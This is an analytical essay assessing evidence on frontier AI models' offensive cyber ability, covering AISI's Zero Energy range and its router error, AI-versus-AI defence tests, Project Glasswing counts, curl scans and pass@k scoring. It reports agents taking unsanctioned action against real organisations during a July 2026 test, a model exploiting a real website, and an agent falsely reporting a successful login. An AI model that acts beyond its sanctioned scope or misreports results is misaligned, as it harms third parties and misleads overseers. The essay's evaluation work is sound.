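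The Last Ones has a planted attack route, and the model starts with access to the network. The range has no active defenders and little defensive software, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it planned harder ones with monitoring and real-time response.

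### Zero Energy

AISI published the first result from those harder ranges on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

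The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate installations of Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and computers, with one each for the general corporate network, management and research. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection (security software on individual machines).

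The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. They had a network connection but no accounts on the company's systems. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the domain's built-in administrator. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints.

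| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable, and the success rate would still be 92% if it counted as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

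The Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models may have improved, but they also had less reason to behave this way in the earlier ranges, where they could follow a planted route without inventing anything.

Two other models solved Zero Energy a combined 23 times, which shows that the range could be solved under the conditions AISI ran. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have left open whether it had a solution, as with any unsolved target.

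But those 23 successes were all on one network, so a single convenient weakness could explain them. Similarly, two bugs explained almost every full exploit in the Firefox 147 test.

#### The router error

One known weakness of this kind arose because AISI had misconfigured the range's router, so connections from the models' starting machine could pass as connections from inside the company. The models were supposed to break into the company's external machines first, but the error let them directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage a domain's accounts.

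The institute says the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise", though nobody had intended this. The main point of Mathur's article, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, is the distinction between starting from that position and breaking in. Many reports of the result said only that the models broke in.

AISI accidentally gave the Astra models an insider's reach into the network, a much better position than it had intended, but no extra credentials or information. The models still had to obtain every credential they used. "Assumed compromise" usually suggests that an attacker starts with a stolen laptop or an ordinary employee's account, and the models had neither. The accidental start may even have been worse in one respect, because an intruder who had taken over an external machine as intended might have found passwords stored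 on it.

#### Other differences from a real company

AISI published a long list of other caveats, which Help Net Security summarises. Not all of them make the range easier than a real network. The conditions in the table below come from AISI, but the effects on difficulty are inferences from them.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on difficulty |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no human or AI response to an intrusion | Easier than a company whose staff act on alarms |
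| Credential Guard and related Windows protections off | Easier than a company that uses them |
| Security patches from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| One narrow goal, the administrator's password hash | Easier than an attack that also has to steal data or cause damage |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Easier than working through the public version of the model |
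| No old, forgotten systems | Harder than most companies |
| No real users | Harder, because there was nobody to deceive |
| No internet connection | Harder, because the models couldn't look anything up |
| A small network | Unclear, with fewer machines to search but also fewer to exploit |
| No cloud services | Unclear, and unusual for a company today |

AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly on virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines. Its absence is a drawback in a test where the models started without credentials and had to obtain them. The lack of a security team probably matters more, because a median run lasted more than 15 hours for one model and almost two days for the other, which would give an alert team plenty of time to notice the attack.

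#### Why AISI calls the result a minimum

AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve it. According to Engadget, the new behaviour AISI saw also led it to believe that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it has published. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

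This reasoning is sound for the conditions AISI tested. A score of 12 out of 12 is the maximum, so a harder version might have shown more ability, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more than $168. The budget mattered because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have stopped at least half of its twelve runs before they succeeded.

But AISI's result doesn't establish a minimum level of performance for attacks from outside the network, or for attacks on a network with Credential Guard enabled and an active security team, because those attacks are harder than the one AISI ran.

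#### What the NCSC made of it

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

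That last judgement goes beyond what the range tested, but it has a reasonable basis. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Criminals already get into companies without AI, so the stage that the router error removed might not have been much of an obstacle at a company with weak outer defences and nobody watching at night. The result is much weaker evidence for a company with few exposed systems and an alert security team. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that these attacks would be detectable, but that detection only helps if the defenders react in time.

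Haigh also expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI finds they lag the leading models by four to six months. An attacker running such a model privately would not have to get past a developer's safeguards, so AISI's choice to test without safeguards would become more realistic. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

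Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason for caution about well-defended targets. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%, respectively. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

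Zero Energy was hardened too, so the two findings seem to conflict. Irregular's full hardening may have included protections that Zero Energy lacked, and the models in its tests did not benefit from AISI's router error. The evasion score is easier to reconcile with AISI's result, because GPT-6 Astra improved at the parts of an attack that Zero Energy tests but hardly changed at evasion, which a range without a security team does not test.

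### Checking the access a model actually had

An evaluator relying on Zero Energy's design documents would have wrongly recorded an outside start. According to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed the router error. A design review is poorly suited to catching this kind of mistake, because the plan can be correct even if the router on the finished network behaves differently.

The most direct check is for a tester to try, before the first run, to reach every system that should be inaccessible from the model's starting machine, and to record the results. The tester should imitate an attacker, because a disguised connection might get through where an ordinary one fails. The tester doesn't need to know how to complete the attack, since the check only covers whether the network's access restrictions match the plan.

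Models can help with the search. In a separate project, AISI asked several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a computing system with many users. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user get at other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and doubted that routine review would have found it. A range has the same kind of hidden combinations of weaknesses, so it makes sense to let a strong model inspect one before a published test. The evaluator should then exclude that run from the results and keep its findings from any model under test.

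During and after a run, the evaluator can check whether events happened in the order the design requires. In Zero Energy, a model was supposed to control an external machine before it touched an internal one. If a log shows contact with a domain controller but no earlier break-in, that is a sign that something is wrong with the network. Irregular's hidden markers could also be used for this check. If each segment contained a unique string, a model finding one too early would reveal a gap in the boundary, even if the run later failed.

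AISI expected no model to solve the range in 2026, but two models then solved it every time. The models' ability may well explain most of this result, but after such a surprising score, an evaluator should look for a fault in the environment before announcing a large improvement.

Irregular has also had a configuration error. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, the testers told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a basic flaw in a real website. OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation. The instructions in a prompt are therefore poor evidence of the access a model had.

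Evaluators can also fail to foresee how a model will use access they gave it deliberately. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber challenge to match the tools of a real attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the evaluations, as described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

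AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, which was safer but took away something that almost every attacker has. A test can thus be easier for the attacker than planned in one respect, the router, and harder than a real attack in another, the missing internet, and nobody can calculate the net effect.

#### What can still be concluded

An error of this kind removes one stage of the attack from the test, but the result is still evidence about the remaining stages. With access to this network's internal systems, both Astra models reached the goal close to 100% of the time. Their success rate from outside would therefore roughly equal their chance of getting past the external machines, which Zero Energy did not measure.

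The comparison between models is also still valid, provided that all three ran on the same faulty network. In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is stronger evidence of its limits than AISI intended, because it failed even with extra help, which is also the reasoning behind the upper-bound argument. It might still have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

AISI's claim that the models found attack paths nobody had deliberately placed is still true, but those paths included AISI's own router error. Exploiting the error took some skill, and the models then still had to defeat encrypted services and obtain credentials. A sceptic could fairly object to the phrase "broke into a hardened network". The evidence supports saying that a model with access to internal systems but no passwords took control of a hardened network that nobody was guarding.

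According to Mathur, AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two success rates will be the access gap for network position, which no experiment discussed so far has measured. AISI will need to describe the inside start carefully, because starting with an employee's account would be easier than starting where the Astra models did.

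### Ranges with an active defender

Zero Energy does not show what would happen against an active defender. A group led by Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds AI agents for cybersecurity, tested this in June 2026 with AI agents on both sides. The company CYBER RANGES provided two simulated networks, one modelled on a business and one on a military organisation. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked under five personas, each imitating a known state-backed hacking group. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or Alias Robotics' own model, alias2-mini.

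Each defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It worked from a monitoring machine with access to logs and security alerts, and used its head start to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and review settings. Once the attack began, it watched for signs of intrusion and responded by blocking addresses, locking accounts or isolating services. The attacker received an entry point and a set of objectives. Both agents worked until about six hours after the defender started.

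A run counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the whole domain or spread to at least three machines. It counted as defended if the attacker took no machines, or took one and could not spread further. All ten runs on the business network ended in compromise, with two to 12 machines lost. None of the ten runs on the military network did; some were successful defences and the others were stalemates. Neither the attacker's persona nor the choice of defending model changed this pattern.

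The network itself, rather than the defenders, may explain most of the military result. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work from the same research line, in which an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over a business range and about 48 cumulative hours to take over a military range with two organisations. In the June experiments, the attacker had five and a half hours. If the military network was even roughly as hard as the earlier one, the attacker would probably have run out of time even without a defender.

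The researchers reply that a longer session would have changed nothing, because the attackers had exhausted their options and were scanning the same systems repeatedly. That is a fair observation about those runs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the defender from the effect of the network. Separating them would require runs on the same network with the defender switched off. The team made that comparison in earlier work, where AI defenders cut the attackers' success rate by 0 to 55%.

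The business network tells us more about the limits of a defender, because an active defender with a head start failed in all ten runs. In eight of them, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control the network. Security software with wide powers can evidently help an intruder who takes it over, so a range with more defensive tools isn't always harder.

These defenders were language models, and a good human team might have done better or worse. As with Zero Energy, the ten runs on each range repeat the same network, so the experiment compares only two networks. Alias Robotics also develops one of the defending models and the framework that ran the agents, which makes this a vendor-reported result. It is hard to tell from the outcome whether the company's stake in these products influenced the result, because its own defender lost every run on the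 business network.

Opus 4.6, the attacker, is already outdated. It completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average and never finished it, while the Astra models solved a much harder range every time. Nobody has published a test of the Astra models on the military network.

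## Comparing the claim with results on real software and live systems

The people who build a test range know what flaws it contains, but nobody knows how many there are in a working network or a widely used program. If a model finds nine flaws in a real target, that could be most of them or a small fraction. Evaluators can instead compare the model with human professionals, or a second model, given the same target under the same conditions. Most published results from real targets lack such a comparison, so readers have to work out what else could explain the number of flaws found.

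### Professionals and agents on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and security professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were accessible only through the university's VPN. The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks findings before submission.

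The testers knew which subnets were in scope and had an account with a student's permissions, so this was a grey-box test. Each valid flaw earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how difficult it was to find and exploit. If a tester confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it, the difficulty points were those for finding it minus a fifth of those for exploiting it.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score |
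|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, lowest to highest | 3–13 | 3–13 | 25.4–111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That rank depends on the scoring rule, since two professionals each found 13 valid flaws and ARTEMIS found nine. The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, most of which only one or two people noticed, so the network probably contained others that nobody found.

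The agents made many more false reports than the professionals. Going by the published percentages, two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen at once.

Graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS to miss real flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through a graphical remote console. ARTEMIS struggled with the console, reported some minor configuration faults in the same product and moved on. But working through text commands helped it elsewhere. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its web page.

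Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, with one attempt of up to two hours at each of five hint levels. ARTEMIS found three of the flaws with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. It found every flaw at one level or another, so they concluded that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. Fang and colleagues had concluded the same about GPT-4. One attempt per hint level is too few to measure how much ARTEMIS's performance depends on inside knowledge.

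The study also shows that scaffolds with similar capture-the-flag scores can perform very differently on a live network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, the same two systems scored 53.2 and 19.4. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for the full ten hours that the researchers counted. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although the same underlying models did not refuse when used in ARTEMIS.

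A quoted cost may not describe the version that performed best. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh of the 15 ranked testers. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the models' fees, not the time of the researcher who watched each run.

The university's defences were not fully realistic either, because its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study is good evidence that an agent with an ordinary account could find serious flaws in a large working network, but not that it could do so unnoticed. The study covered only one network and scored a single run of each agent, so the exact ranking could easily change if it were repeated.

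#### What newer models have done

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old models. The success of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy suggests that agents would do better if the university network test were repeated, although Zero Energy was a simulation with no one defending it.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in an autonomous scaffold on three public practice machines. The model was given each machine's name, operating system, address and objective, and it solved all three. The open model Kimi K2.5 was run in an older scaffold, in which a person typed in the commands it proposed. It solved one machine and completed about half the steps on the other two.

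The model, the scaffold and the degree of autonomy all changed at once, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. All three machines also have published solutions that the models may have seen in training. Lovelace and colleagues excluded runs that were interrupted by a provider's restrictions or that reached a budget limit while still making progress, so their results are a poor guide to how an agent would do with an ordinary account and a fixed budget. Finding a way into one practice machine is also a much smaller task than searching 8,000 real ones.

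The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real organisations' systems during tests show that such intrusions are possible. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the agents were not working through a defined set of real targets.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is much larger than any of these studies. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, and also used the model to scan open-source projects. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 400 of them.

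The partners' total may seem plausible, but outsiders can't yet check it because Anthropic withheld most of the details to give users time to install fixes. Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company is asking people to trust it. Withholding details of an unfixed flaw is normal practice, but his complaint fairly describes the evidence.

The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. On 2 November, it showed these counts for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models combined.

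| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 | – |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 | 17% of those proposed |
| The firms confirmed | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Maintainers received after outside review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Maintainers received without that review | 3,225 | – |
| Maintainers received in total | 5,087 | 13% of those proposed |
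| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | 71% of those received |
| Maintainers patched | 629 | 12% of those received |

The 94% applies only to findings the firms have reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe, so the rate for the other 31,590 could be higher or lower. The firms reproduce each flaw before confirming it, so their verdict is much better evidence than the model's. However, Anthropic engaged the firms, and its confirmed total includes previously reported flaws and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

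Some evidence already suggests that the unreviewed total was too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified findings by 8 October. The dashboard's November figure for such reports is 3,225, about a third lower, although the scanning continued. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, and that it stopped counting these and some that it had withdrawn.

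#### How severe the flaws were

Anthropic's headline figures often concern high- and critical-severity flaws, so the severity ratings need checking as well. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

Anthropic multiplied the 6,202 findings by 62.4% and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws. If the examined findings resemble the rest, this estimate is reasonable, and quoting all 6,202 would overstate the number of severe flaws by more than half.

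Maintainers were more critical of Claude's severity ratings than the reviewers were, at least in the cases with public ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). These findings may not be typical, but both comparisons suggest that Claude tends to overrate severity.

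#### What a low patch count means

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, calls the repair rate "a staggering failure". Garrity counts 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, which is only 15 more than in September. But Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, up from 421 when Garrity checked in September, so by that count maintainers fixed about 208 more in two months. Garrity had already noticed the discrepancy, but nobody has published a full explanation, so the 217 is not reliable on its own.

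A low patch count is weak evidence that the findings are false. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic considers the patch count a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, although it lags. That seems right, because a patch means someone responsible for the software thought the problem was worth fixing.

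VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because early disclosure is supposed to let people fix flaws before attackers exploit them. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits if customers think a long list of flaws needs sorting.

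The ledger is more useful than either total for checking a particular finding. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint computed from the details, and releases the details later. Anyone can then confirm that Anthropic has not changed its account of the flaw since publishing the hash. The hash does not show that the flaw is real, so the reader still needs a reproduction, a patch or the maintainer's verdict to establish that.

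Nearly all of this evidence comes from work with inside access. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic scanned code that anyone can read. Glasswing, like Anthropic's launch tests, is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a closed web service.

### More flaws or more searching?

Epoch AI looked for Glasswing's effect in public records rather than Anthropic's totals. It counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs recorded for 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

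These organisations were also searching harder than before. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Suppose a company spent $100,000 a month on searches and found ten severe flaws, then spent $400,000 a month with the same model and found 36. Its total would have risen by 260% without any improvement in the model. A better model might have produced the same rise on the old budget, so we can't tell from the CVE count which of the two happened.

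A month's records are also hard to match to a particular search, because organisations publish flaws some time after they find them. All 21 organisations used Mythos Preview, so they provide no comparison with companies that spent more on searching but used other models.

Mozilla's results are somewhat more informative, because they compare two named models on the same program. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 searched first and presumably found some of the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive. But Anthropic's summary does not include the budget or staff time for either search, so a difference in spending could still explain some of the increase.

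A company can separate the two effects on its own software:

1. Choose one version of the software and keep it unchanged throughout the test.
2. Give the old and new models the same files, running copy, scaffold and spending limit.
3. Remove each model's notes and findings before the other starts.
4. Have the same reviewers check all findings without knowing which model produced them.
5. Repeat each search several times, because one run may be unusually good or bad.

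The overlap between the two models' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If one model finds 40 real flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same, the second has found half of the first model's flaws. If the two searches were independent, the second would also have found about half of all the flaws, which implies about 60 in total. Both models tend to find the easy flaws, so the searches are not independent and the true total is probably higher.

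### Why curl is a hard test

A Mythos scan of curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, contrasts with Glasswing's large numbers. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the scan of about 178,000 lines of code in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The scan report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

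Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. An improvement was unusually hard to show on his project because developers had tested the code with automatic tools for years, and three AI products had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those fixed vulnerabilities.

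The order in which developers use tools can greatly affect how many flaws each one finds. In an invented example, a program contains 100 flaws and the first tool finds 60. A better tool could find 80, including all of those 60, but if developers use it after fixing them, it finds only 20. Judged by raw counts, the worse tool would look three times as good. Stenberg makes the same point about comparing numbers, so his scepticism rests on the kind of problems found as well as the count.

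Curl still had flaws after heavy auditing. Later in May, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, presumably including the one from Mythos. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more fixes for October, including one for a "rather significant" flaw. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

Some of those flaws may not have been in the code that Mythos scanned, but others probably were, so the scan is poor evidence that little remained to find. Somebody else ran it for Stenberg, and he gives no budget or number of attempts. A longer search might have found more. The result is useful evidence against the idea that Mythos will find a long list of serious flaws in any program, but it does not show how much Mythos could find in curl.

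#### The second scan

Curl later joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to open-source projects that ask for them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first batch, received on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low.

The maintainers confirmed five of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was more worrying because its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

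The scanner therefore identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but a vulnerability in only five, or 11%. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. Even so, Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability". Anthropic does not appear to have officially said which model the scanner uses, so the result is better evidence about the service than about any one model.

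### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber, the benchmark without planted attack routes, also tests models on real products, but unlike Glasswing it has a fixed set of challenges. On the same version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
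| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

The total more than doubled, which is good evidence of an improvement on real products. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A claim such as "Astra solves 39% of hard real-world targets" would therefore rely on a label that did not predict difficulty well for either model.

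Irregular's 38% success rate also combines different kinds of task and access, so it does not measure how often the model would succeed as an outsider with no inside information. Some challenges require the model to find an unknown flaw, while others let it exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. The amount of code the model can see also varies, and Irregular does not publish separate success rates for challenges with and without source code.

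Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run code on the server, though an attacker would need network access to that server. It also ran code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a full attack would have needed a second flaw. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. It practised on message databases of its own before touching the target message.

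Irregular evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. Other developers also report results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI lists scores from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Google has published one too. Irregular depends on these developers for early access, but it was at least willing to publish Astra's zero on Elite challenges.

### The people around the model

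Companies that used these models report that the work took a lot of skill. Tenable assigned 11 security experts to test Mythos Preview for a month. They checked whether an attacker could reach the flaws it reported and whether existing protections already stopped them, and concluded that only a fraction of its many findings exposed the company to a real threat. Tenable does not state the fraction. Running the same prompt again changed the number and severity of findings by up to 30%, which is another reason for caution about a single scan such as curl's.

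Tokens were a large cost, as was the experts' time. One Tenable analyst used more than 10 billion tokens in a month, at a cost of $41,700. It is therefore hard for another company to apply a claim that a model found a given number of flaws unless it knows how much was spent on both tokens and checking.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports similar experiences from mid-May. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the findings were false positives at first, but the rate fell as the company gave the models more knowledge of its products. Cisco, which makes network equipment, warned that the models made false claims often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". It got better results by making the models state claims in a form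 they could then check.

Unlike these companies, curl's maintainers have no commercial interest in stressing the need for skilled people, but they also had to spend hours deciding which findings mattered.

Attackers may need less help than companies do. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that attackers already have the relevant expertise. They also have less checking to do. A company has to sort through every report, decide which flaws matter and repair them without breaking its software. An attacker can discard false reports after trying them and needs only one flaw that works.

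## Checking how successes were counted

An attacker who needs only one working exploit can ignore failed attempts. Some published scores ignore them too, so those scores depend on how many times the testers let the model try. This is inflation by scoring, which can occur at any access level and is easier to correct than inflation by access. Testers who kept a record of every attempt can recount the old runs under a different rule, but they have to run the model again to learn how it would have done without the source code.

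### How extra attempts raise a score

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt. The formula for pass@k then takes three steps.

1. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
3. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

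A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its pass@10 is about 97%. With a 5% chance per attempt, its pass@10 is about 40%.

The formula describes a single task, so *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) applies it to each task separately and averages the results. Applying it to a benchmark's average score can give a very wrong answer. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten tasks, ten attempts at each should solve nearly all of them. If it always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, its average is also 30%, but extra attempts add nothing.

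Real benchmarks lie somewhere in between. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that preceded today's Codex coding agent, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. If all the problems had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically every one.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Chen and colleagues make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Their estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their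 Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show. For one success in 16 attempts, the simpler formula gives a pass@12 of 54%, while the unbiased method gives 75%.

### When retries are a fair assumption

Pass@k is fair for offline code analysis, where the attacker can reset the target after each failure, provided that the attacker can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle, meaning a way to identify the correct attempt. They found that an improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers' tests could pick a correct answer out of 100. When the researchers instead submitted the answer in which the model was most confident, the rate was 44.5%. An attacker who runs each exploit on a private copy of the program has an oracle, because they can see whether the exploit works, but a company with 100 unverified bug reports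 has to pay someone to check them.

On a live target, a failed attempt can end the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of raising an alarm that shuts the attacker out. The chance of failing without raising an alarm, and so getting another attempt, is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + …) = 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. Ten attempts already come very close to that limit, so the alarm cuts the chance of success within ten attempts from 97% to about 46%.

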